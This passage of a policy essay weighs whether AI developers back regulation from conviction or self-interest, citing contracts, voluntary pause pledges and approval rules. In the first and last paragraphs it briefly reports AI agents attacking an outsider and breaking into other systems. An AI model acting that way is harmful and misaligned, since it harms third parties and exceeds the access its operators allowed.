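The evidence that a developer believes in its stated position is strongest for Anthropic, which supported some binding rules early, opposed the White House on the freeze, accepted the loss of a government contract and has the best safety ratings. OpenAI may plausibly have changed its mind, since it saw its own agents attack an outsider, stopped some of its work and asked for rules it had once opposed. Google's and Meta's resistance could also be sincere, as many people with no stake in AI share their worries about badly designed law.

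Those who think self-interest explains more can argue that the rules these companies endorse mostly require what they already do or have promised. Their support is much more conditional when a rule might let officials stop a model. OpenAI resists approval before release, and Anthropic would require the government to go to court to stop one. Four of the five have also weakened their promises to pause voluntarily. Self-interest explains this broad pattern well, but it explains the lost Pentagon contract and Anthropic's opposition to the freeze less well.

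A developer's conduct may also serve its commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI sell to banks, hospitals and governments, which have good reason to avoid a supplier whose agents break into other systems. Good security therefore attracts customers, and a law that forces rivals to match it protects the company's investment in security. A manager at such a company could want the law for both moral and commercial reasons without having to choose between them. An outsider could learn which reason was stronger only if a legislature proposed a rule that hurt the company more than its rivals.
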